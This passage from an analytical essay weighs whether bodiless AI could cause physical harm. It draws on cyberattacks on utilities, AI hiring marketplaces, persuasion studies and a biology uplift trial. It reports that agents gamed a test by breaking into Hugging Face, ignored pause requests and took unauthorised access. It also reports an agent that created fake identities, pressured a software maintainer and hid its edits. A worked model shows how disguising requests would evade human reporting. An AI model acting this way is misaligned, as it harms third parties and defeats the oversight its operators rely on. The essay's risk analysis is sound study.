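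But if all 300 houses have the same lock, the chance of ten or more successes is 1%, about ten times as high. Shared weaknesses make minor harm less likely and major harm more likely. People trying to make society resilient should therefore worry less about how often a system succeeds than about how many things could fail at once when it succeeds.

The speed of repair also matters. If an attacker breaks three things a day and each takes two days to mend, about six are broken at any time. If mending takes two weeks, the number rises to about 42, even though the attacker is no more capable. These rates are invented, but for any steady rate of damage, the number broken at any time is that rate multiplied by the repair time. Some losses, such as deaths, can't be repaired.

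If a system tried to keep control of a society, the advantage would shift to the people trying to remove it. The system would have to defeat every attempt, and it would also have to maintain itself, including providing the electricity and spare parts that people now supply. If each attempt had, for illustration, a 1% chance of success, people who could make 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. As with the burglar, that figure depends on people being able to try again after each failure.

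## Harm through computer networks

A program on a computer network can try to break into computers on another continent without physically moving, and it avoids most of the difficulties that stopped the robots and the driverless cars.

A program that connects to another computer gets back text, such as a list of files or an error message, so it doesn't have to identify objects through a wet camera lens. Language models learned from text, including many software manuals and public discussions of security flaws.

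A program's actions over a network are also exact. It may choose the wrong command, but the command reaches the other computer as written, whereas a robot's gripper can miss a mug by a few millimetres. A method that works once will usually work on any computer with the same software and settings, but a robot that has learned to turn one sock inside out may fail with the next.

On a computer network, a rejected command takes a fraction of a second, wears nothing out and usually leaves the target unchanged, so a system can try again many times. Even if each attempt has a small chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds can be large, as with the burglar who tries 300 doors, provided that the failures don't share a cause and nobody notices them. Services crash and connections drop, but a rainstorm doesn't make the text a system receives harder to read.

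Unlike a chessboard, a computer network is an open environment. An intruder can't list in advance what another organisation has on its computers, and the staff may change the passwords or throw the intruder out. With both unknowns and opponents involved, neither the robots' failures nor high scores on puzzles can settle how well AI would do there.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests AI models by letting them attack mock company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one such attack, which takes 32 steps, from a first look around the network to complete control of it. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

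In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, going from three successes in ten attempts to six would mean cutting the failure rate per step from about 3.7% to 1.6%. With only ten attempts, some of that improvement may be luck. The longer trend is clearer on expert-level tasks that each test a single skill. No model completed any of these before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

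AISI also tracks the longest hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours, so the tests are now too easy to measure its limit.

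These were easy targets, though. AISI had already given the models access to the network, so they didn't have to get in from outside. Nobody was watching for intruders, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is now building tests with active defences.

Networks also put a system in touch with people, and in one incident during AISI's testing, agents put pressure on a software maintainer.

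### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI has gone further in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that this was its first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them.
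- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

The model Astra had trouble coordinating the fingers of a robot hand, but in tests led by experts it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and built working attacks on both. It also found two unknown flaws during a test meant to cover known ones.

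OpenAI sells Astra, so outsiders should treat the rating with some care. But the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections, which makes the rating harder to dismiss as advertising. A more important limitation is that the published evidence mostly concerns flaws in software. A browser may be very well protected, but it doesn't respond to an attack in progress as people can. There is much less evidence about long campaigns against an organisation whose staff are fighting back.

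Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly with added protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In tests using requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI also uses separate monitoring software, which should catch some of those, and restricts the most advanced capabilities to approved users.

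### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this without any person telling them to, and got into part of the production systems that run the company's service.

OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

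*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others, which often delegated parts of the work.

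Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them over a thousand full transcripts but could remove non-public information from what they published. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read much of it. They describe these agents as often unreliable, so the counts are approximate.

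The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face for a trivial reason, which was to do well on a test. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents had found a shortcut to the hidden data, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to reject an answer obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions.

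OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check that worried the agents. They could have submitted the answer they already had, so the attack gained them nothing. They also interfered with one another, and some ignored requests to pause.

A sceptic might compare the agents to the robotaxi, because they misunderstood a situation that nobody had prepared them for and persisted with the wrong plan for days. A robot that did this would probably spend the time pushing at a closed door. Because the agents were on a network, their persistence took them into another company's systems. Their poor judgement contributed to the harm and did not protect Hugging Face.

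### What the intruders did, and who stopped them

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, according to OpenAI's technical report. They gained full control of at least one machine, obtained passwords and similar credentials, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset.

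Agents also did damage inside OpenAI. They overloaded a service that supplied software to the test machines, and it crashed on 4 July. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or its customers' data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the company's public models and datasets. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours rather than the days they would normally expect. The commercial models they tried first blocked their requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they switched to a freely available model running on their own computers.

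At that point, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. It had missed an earlier chance on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were exchanging messages. The alert was of little use because the staff on call didn't understand what the failure meant and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

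The damage was modest partly because the agents were not aiming to cause it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An intruder with the same access who wanted to cause damage could presumably have done much more. However, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the intrusion. That is plausible, since it deliberately ran the test without them, but the claim is based on the company's own tests after the event.

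### Machinery that is already in place

The Hugging Face agents affected only computers and data. But software can also move physical things without a robot of its own, by controlling machinery that people have already installed. One task at the DARPA contest required a robot to find, grip and twist a valve. In a modern waterworks, a motor turns the valve when a small industrial computer sends it a signal, and that computer may take instructions over a network. Anyone or any program able to send that signal can turn the valve without having to find or grip it.

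People carried out the known attacks of this kind, and officials or analysts usually suspected a government. These cases show what can happen to the machinery once an intruder reaches it, but not whether an AI system could do the same.

The most famous example is Stuxnet, a program security researchers discovered in 2010. It sabotaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's plant in Natanz. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed there, probably over a few months around the end of 2009. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium.

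Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian grid affected far more people for much less time. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (2026) dates the attacks from 2015. On 23 December that year, about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies lost power. Staff drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand after outages of one to six hours. Almost a year later, an attack on a single substation near Kyiv cut off roughly a fifth of the electricity the capital was using at that hour. Staff again restored power by hand, in a little over an hour.

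Poland was luckier on 29 December 2025, when hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson and notes that they came during cold weather and snowstorms. Bad weather doesn't hinder an attack over a network, but it can make the consequences much worse for the people affected.

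Even so, the attackers failed to affect energy production or distribution, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026), so customers had no outage. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) later revealed that the campaign had also targeted a second heat and power plant that month, and investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

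### The water attacks of July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 water and wastewater facilities in Minnesota at once. National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026) reports that some towns asked residents to use less water because little was in storage, and others had equipment fail and switched to manual operation. Utilities in at least seven states eventually reported attacks to the FBI. The effects included flooding and lost water pressure, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities told people to boil their water.

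Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, is a fairly typical victim. A local operator arrived on a Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. The town used water from a storage tank while workers took manual control of the pump, and they got it working again within a couple of hours, NPR reported. Alpena Township in Michigan was affected even less. It lost remote monitoring of its water and sewer systems, but both services continued, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack*.

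Officials suspected Iran, which was at war with the United States, but the US government hadn't formally blamed anyone when these accounts appeared. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told NPR that he couldn't remember so many targets having their operations affected at once.

In a longer outage that same month, suspected Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days, according to newspaper sources cited in Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). The minister responsible described the plant as a small-scale generator. The shutdown had no noticeable effect on the country's electricity supply because other plants could make up the difference.

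### Breaking a machine takes more than reaching it

The attackers in Minnesota caused a lot of trouble, apparently without needing to know much about any particular town's waterworks. If operators can't see or control a pump, they have a problem whether or not the intruder knows what the pump is for. But this kind of outage ends when the operators get control back.

Lasting damage is harder to cause. Engineers expect machines to go wrong, so they fit them with protections such as relief valves and automatic cut-outs. Some of these are purely mechanical and work regardless of a computer's commands. Someone who wants to wreck the equipment has to know what it can't withstand and which protections would act first. Stuxnet's makers knew the plant at Natanz in great detail and reportedly tested their program on real centrifuges of the same type. Such preparation requires slow, expensive physical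 trials, much like Edison's search for a filament.

The second Ukrainian attack shows how easily such a plan can fail. Analysts at Dragos later concluded that the attackers had meant to cause lasting damage to the grid's equipment, which would have cut power for far longer than an hour. The equipment survived because the attackers made mistakes.

Gaps in physical knowledge therefore limit an AI system, but it can gain some of that knowledge without physical competence. It doesn't need hands to read a manual or a wiring diagram, and an intruder may find both on the victim's own computers. It would lack knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which valve sticks in winter or what a worker replaced last spring. Chris Hughes, one of two operators who run the water and wastewater systems in Cavendish, Vermont, has this kind of knowledge. NPR reported that operators like him think it might be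 difficult to poison a town's water remotely, but that conversations with security experts persuaded him that an attacker might be able to burst a pipe.

AISI's Cooling Tower test simulates an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the test didn't show what it could do with the plant's machinery. The May version completed the test in three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder, no other model had ever passed.

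At least one AI model can go all the way from a computer network to the controls of a simulated plant. But a simulated plant contains only what its designers put in, and this one had no operators to notice that something was wrong. The result is fairly good evidence that models will be able to reach the controls of poorly defended plants, but weaker evidence that they could do lasting damage there, because a real plant would have old parts and undocumented repairs that no simulation included.

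### Why hands on the pump shorten an outage

Manual operation works so well as a fallback because it doesn't depend on the system that has failed. An attacker who has taken over a pump's controls can't stop a worker next to the pump from running it by hand. Waymo's stalled cars all had to wait for the same remote staff, but in Minnesota the people who could fix each plant were already in the town, so thirty plants could recover at the same time.

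Quick repairs also limit how much is down at once. If attacks came at the same rate, four-day repairs, like those at the British power plant, would leave 48 times as many plants down at any moment as two-hour repairs.

But this protection depends on having enough people who know what to do. Remote control saves a town from paying someone to stay at the plant all day, but it also leaves the town with fewer people to send when it fails. Braham also had a tank of stored water to use in the meantime, whereas electricity companies have no equivalent that could supply a whole city for long. Manual control also cannot run a broken machine, and a large transformer, which utilities usually have to order specially, can take more than a year to replace.

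Some operators avoid the problem by keeping machinery off the internet. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had done this deliberately because keeping connected equipment secure would cost too much. Even operators with money find it hard to update their equipment, much of which is decades old. Water and power companies also tend to use the same kinds of equipment, so one flaw can expose many of them. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems.

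### How far up the scale this reaches

None of the attacks on machinery quite reached the lowest of the four levels, wide disruption, which means affecting large numbers of people for days. The 2015 attack in Ukraine affected enough people but was over in hours, while the British plant was down for days and hardly anyone noticed.

In May 2021, criminals broke into the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline down for about five days as a precaution, and filling stations across the south-east ran out of fuel. The attackers didn't need to understand pipelines to cause this, because the company stopped the flow itself.

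AI systems now appear to have most of what such an attack requires. In tests, they can take over a poorly defended network from start to finish, and hundreds of agents working together have broken into a real company. Many operators are poorly defended in the same way. AI could therefore pose a real threat of wide disruption through networks, even if it never learns to cope with an unexpected rainstorm. In the near term, the most likely cause is misuse, since a person could choose the target and supply any local knowledge the system lacked. An accident like the one in July could also cause such disruption if the agents happened to get into a utility's network. The main uncertainty is how well these attacks would work against alert defenders who have AI of their own, as Hugging Face did.

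The case that such attacks could cause mass casualties is much weaker. None of them is known to have killed anyone. To kill large numbers, an attacker would probably have to cut off a city's heat, power or clean water for weeks, which would require breaking equipment at many sites or preventing people from running it by hand. The group that attacked Poland targeted a large heating plant in cold, snowy weather and still didn't interrupt the supply. This single failure by one group would be less reassuring if many more attackers could make attempts of the same quality.

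There is even less evidence that humans could lose control permanently. The July agents acted for days without the knowledge of the people responsible for them, which OpenAI itself calls a "warning shot". But they were running on OpenAI's computers, and the company could stop them once it realised what was happening. Hugging Face rebuilt its machines and carried on. To keep control permanently, a system would have to survive both responses, and nothing in these cases suggests that the agents could have. To cause human extinction, it would also have to overcome every other human response and then keep power stations running without people.

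## Harm through people who act on a system's behalf

Software can't operate all equipment over a network. Some valves have no motor, and operators like Brandon Huston in Minnesota keep their machinery off the internet on purpose. To reach such equipment, a system without a body would need a person to go there. It would have to give that person a plan and a reason to follow it, which might be money, an argument, a lie or a threat. The person would be able to see and handle the equipment and cope with rain.

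People have long divided work this way. The owner of a courier firm can send a parcel across a flooded city from an office abroad, because the rider sees the water and takes another road. If software can use people like this, it can act in the physical world without adapting to surprises itself, which contradicts the second premise of the argument from rain. But people, unlike motors, can object, and a rider who finds out what is in the parcel may take it to the police.

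How likely a person is to refuse to help an AI system, or to report it, depends on why they are helping. *Memetic Judo #2* lists people who don't know they are working for an AI, people who think it is on their side, victims of blackmail, and people who themselves want to do harm. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of a job has little reason to refuse it, while a blackmail victim has a strong reason to report the blackmailer but may be too afraid to do so.

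### The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI without a body isn't trapped on its owner's servers as long as it can interact with users or the internet. They say it could get people to act for it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them, much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison.

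They also give examples of software unintentionally prompting people to act. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, a chatbot model prone to flattery, many users demanded it back. A language model also caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

The crime bosses show that someone can direct physical acts from inside a cell. But a boss usually has old friends outside, a reputation for paying his debts, and men who will punish anyone who cheats him. A new AI system would have none of these. GPT-4o's users were asking a company to keep a product they liked, and the crowd at the parade expected an evening's entertainment. These two examples show that software can get people to do easy or pleasant things, which is much easier than getting them to do dangerous or criminal ones.

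Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that they are worried about a much smarter AI that deliberately seeks helpers, so today's cases show only the minimum of what such an AI could do. That argument depends on a forecast of how well the AI could persuade people. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 can at least show how far existing systems have got.

### Agents as organisers and employers

In June 2025, four AI agents organised an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story that AI models had written. The agents ran mostly on their own for two hours a day, each with a computer and internet access, and shared a group chat that the public could join. They emailed venues, made a website and found a human host. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people came, against a goal of 100.

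Agents in the same project later recruited volunteers to clean up two parks. Thirteen people signed up, and one clean-up took place before the scheduled events, according to AI Digest. The agents repeatedly put the wrong date in the calendar file, and email filters quarantined many of their confirmations. The volunteers sorted out much of this among themselves, and one of them brought a group of four. People who agree with a plan will often fix its mistakes, so an organiser with a good cause can succeed despite being fairly incompetent.

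Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, has let them hire staff. When its café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Another agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers for the company's shop in San Francisco. Luna had a budget of just under $100,000 and got the shop ready to open, but failed to schedule any staff for opening day, SFist (2026) reported.

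These agents had a lot of human support. Andon Labs signed the shop's three-year lease, legally employs the two workers, and guarantees their pay. Applicants were joining a real company that they could look up and, if necessary, sue. An agent that had escaped its owners' control would have to find a company willing to act on its behalf, or invent one and risk someone discovering that it was fake.

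A casual errand requires less trust than a job. Semafor, citing a WIRED report, describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, detected that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

### A marketplace for human hands

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website meant to make such errands routine, in February 2026. People list their skills, location and price, and an AI agent can search the list, post a task and pay through the site. One early listing offered $100 for standing in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid the person to hold it. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* judged the site probably a gimmick.

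Many people are willing to be hired. RentAHuman claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and its page *Hire humans for any task* now advertises over 787,000 profiles. Paid work is much scarcer. A reporter spent two days looking for jobs on the site and earned nothing, according to the headline of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

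*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through the site's automated connections, and the median price across the site was $25 per worker. One automated account sought someone to deliver a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another, under a heading about needing a body, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell. People can use automated connections too, so the researchers couldn't rule out a person behind any of these accounts.

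Judging by the paper's slightly inconsistent figures, the 303 listings had filled less than 3% of their 12,049 places for workers. Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job ads on the site probably also counts places rather than listings. Only 14 listings required someone to be at a particular location.

By 31 May, physical work had become common on RentAHuman. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) had people read 779 task listings, all but one from that site, and found that 48.5% required some action in the physical world. Only 72 listings were labelled as having an agent or bot as the employer, while 676 were labelled human. These labels are unreliable, because in February the site had labelled almost every listing as human, including all 99 that came through automated connections. Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty.

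Hiring someone also creates a new problem, because the software can't directly check whether they did the job. Over a third of the 779 listings called for a photograph as proof, and about a quarter called for a video. A worker can stage a photograph, so a careful employer might pay a second person to check the work.

Workers know little about the errands they run, which is more worrying than the number of errands. Seven of the February listings involved phoning a public library and sending the answers to a web address where software would collect them. Calling a library to check a fact is harmless, but a worker would receive much the same instructions if the real aim were to learn when a building was empty. Mehta and Deshkumar also found plainly dubious requests, including one to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person.

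AI agents can therefore probably pay people to do small physical jobs, though the known examples are few and mostly trivial. None of these sources describes a hired helper causing serious harm on an AI system's behalf.

### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

People will run errands for money, but persuasion might get them to do things they wouldn't do for $25. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. Most of the team came from Oxford University and AISI, the British body that ran the mock network attacks.

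In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A comparison group had a neutral chat about something else. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

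The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the neutral chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

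The last experiment measured action instead of opinion. People talked with an AI or with one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with a canvasser increased the average donation by 6.6p, and talking with the AI increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

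Both effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again, mostly about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Fading matters less for a single errand, because the helper only has to stay persuaded for an afternoon. It matters more for a plan that lasts a year, because the helper has time to have second thoughts and tell a friend.

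These are impressive results against strong opponents, but the task was fairly easy. The participants had signed up for paid studies and typically talked for 10 to 14 minutes, whereas most people would ignore a long message from a stranger. Giving part of a £1 bonus to a famous charity also costs little and feels good. The experiments didn't test whether an AI could get anyone to do something they thought was wrong, and techniques that raised 21p for children may be of little use for that.

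A computer system trying to recruit people doesn't need to persuade the average person, because it can hold many conversations at once and needs only a few to agree. The threat then depends partly on how the people who refuse respond.

### The maintainer who said no

In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had tried to manipulate real people without being instructed to. It had run a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, mostly in one agent's long campaign.

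AISI's *Incident Report* describes how that agent tried to insert malicious code into a free software project that the public uses. Maintainers, the volunteers and staff who look after such software, have to approve any change. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name.

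The agent also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in a secure environment built for that purpose. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security staff noticed the activity on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and they shut down all the runs within an hour.

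The test conditions encouraged this behaviour. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs mistakenly given them instructions that made the challenge look impossible to solve as intended. It isn't clear when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI going rogue hides the human decisions behind the incident, and she worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the agents' behaviour more seriously, because models from several developers have now chosen methods that nobody authorised.

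Mitchell is right that people supplied the goal and the access, but nobody told the agent to invent colleagues who would vouch for its code. In some runs, agents went beyond their task even though they could have completed it properly. The agent tried to get the maintainer's approval rather than physical help, but it could use the same approach on someone with a key to a building.

The maintainer's refusal was an effective defence that required no knowledge of AI, but it was fragile. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. A tired maintainer might have approved the change, and an agent that can create new identities can repeat the request under a new identity or send it to someone else.

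### Plans that need many helpers

A burglar's chance of success depends on how often a failed attempt gets him caught. The same is true of a system recruiting helpers. Suppose that each person it approaches agrees with probability *a*, reports it with probability *r*, and otherwise ignores it. If a single report ends the plan, the chance of recruiting one helper before anyone reports it is *a* / (*a* + *r*). For *k* helpers, the chance is that fraction multiplied by itself *k* times:

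(*a* / (*a* + *r*))^*k*

The table uses an invented *a* of 10%.

| Helpers needed | 0.1% report it | 1% report it | 5% report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 3 | 97% | 75% | 30% |
| 10 | 91% | 39% | 2% |
| 50 | 61% | 1% | practically 0% |

A plan that needs only one or two helpers is hard to stop through reporting, even if one person reports the request for every two who agree to it. But one that needs fifty is very unlikely to succeed unless almost nobody reports it. Reporting is therefore a serious obstacle to any plan that needs a whole workforce, such as getting people to keep an AI's power stations running against their own interests.

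A system that needed many helpers would do better to make each job look innocent than to argue people into a crime. If better persuasion doubled the share of people who agreed, from 10% to 20%, and 5% still reported the system, its chance of recruiting ten helpers would rise from 2% to 11%. If the system instead disguised the request so well that only 1% reported it, and 10% still agreed, the chance would rise to 39%.

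However, disguising a plan's purpose makes helpers less able to keep it on track when something unexpected happens. People are good at coping with surprises partly because they know what they are trying to achieve. The volunteers in the parks could correct a wrong date because they knew what the event was for. If the man with the parcel in Barcelona thinks it is a birthday present, he may wait for the rain to stop or leave it with a neighbour. Both are sensible ways to handle a present, but either could ruin a plan that depended on the exact time. To prevent this, the system would have to foresee the surprises and cover them in its instructions, which is difficult in an open environment.

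A report also ends a plan only if the person who receives it understands it. OpenAI's staff received an alert about their agents in June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and let the test continue. A police officer who hears about an odd request to photograph a back door may see no crime in it. But one good report can do more damage to a plan than the formula implies, because a screenshot posted online warns everyone else the system might approach.

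Money is a weaker obstacle, at least for ordinary errands. At February's median price, a hundred workers would cost $2,500, and paying twice that to have each job checked would still be cheap. *Memetic Judo #2* suggests that an AI could raise money through online work or theft. Dangerous or illegal jobs would presumably cost far more, and the people who take them may cheat an employer who can't pursue them.

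### Whether advice can replace skilled hands

The most alarming plans need very few helpers. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". The fear is that it could have them make a dangerous virus, which would then spread without further help. Refusal and reporting offer less protection when a plan needs so few people, and whether the assistants could do the work matters more.

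Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, know-how that people can't fully put into words. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but a beginner can't learn that from a recipe that says "knead until smooth". Laboratory work depends on a good deal of tacit knowledge, such as recognising at a glance that cells are unhealthy. A language model trained on text might therefore pass a written biology exam and still be poor at teaching laboratory work.

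Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Both groups worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

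The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI helped or hindered. The group with AI succeeded more often in four of the five individual tasks, though. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

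Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them, but a tenfold improvement looks very unlikely. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in the sequence would be a mistake, because the same model gave an estimate of only 1.3 times for all three central tasks together, with a similarly wide interval.

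The trial was also less able to detect a difference than its designers had intended. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. The actual rates were far lower, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. But the AI group got further through the work even when they didn't finish, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 points the researchers tracked.

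The participants' opinions fit the idea of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because videos show what to do with your hands. People with AI thought it less useful at the end than they had near the start. Manual skill wasn't the only problem, because the models also often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and beginners were in a poor position to spot the mistakes. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it usually takes a mentor to teach it, but it turned out to be the easier part.

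A more accurate model would fix the wrong answers even if it were no better at teaching manual skill. The trial is therefore little evidence about the systems of late 2026. Participants didn't have GPT-5 until 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer errors. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the most harm the best systems could do. Practice in using AI might also help, since 40% of the group never showed the models a picture of their work.

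### Skilled people, and machines that do the work

Automation could reduce the need for skilled manual work. A laboratory robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between fixed positions works in conditions like those in which AgiBot's machines checked tablet computers almost without error. Hong and colleagues had no such equipment in their trial, and they give this as a reason later results could differ. But someone still has to stock the machines and clean up spills. If the laboratory belongs to a company that takes orders from customers, its staff can also ask what an order is for.

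The trial is even weaker evidence about experts. A trained biologist already has the skills that the novices lacked, and can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues cite cases of AI speeding up trained researchers' work. Advice might supply exactly what such a person is missing, so the benefit could be much larger than 1.4. It could also be smaller if the expert already knew most of what the AI advised.

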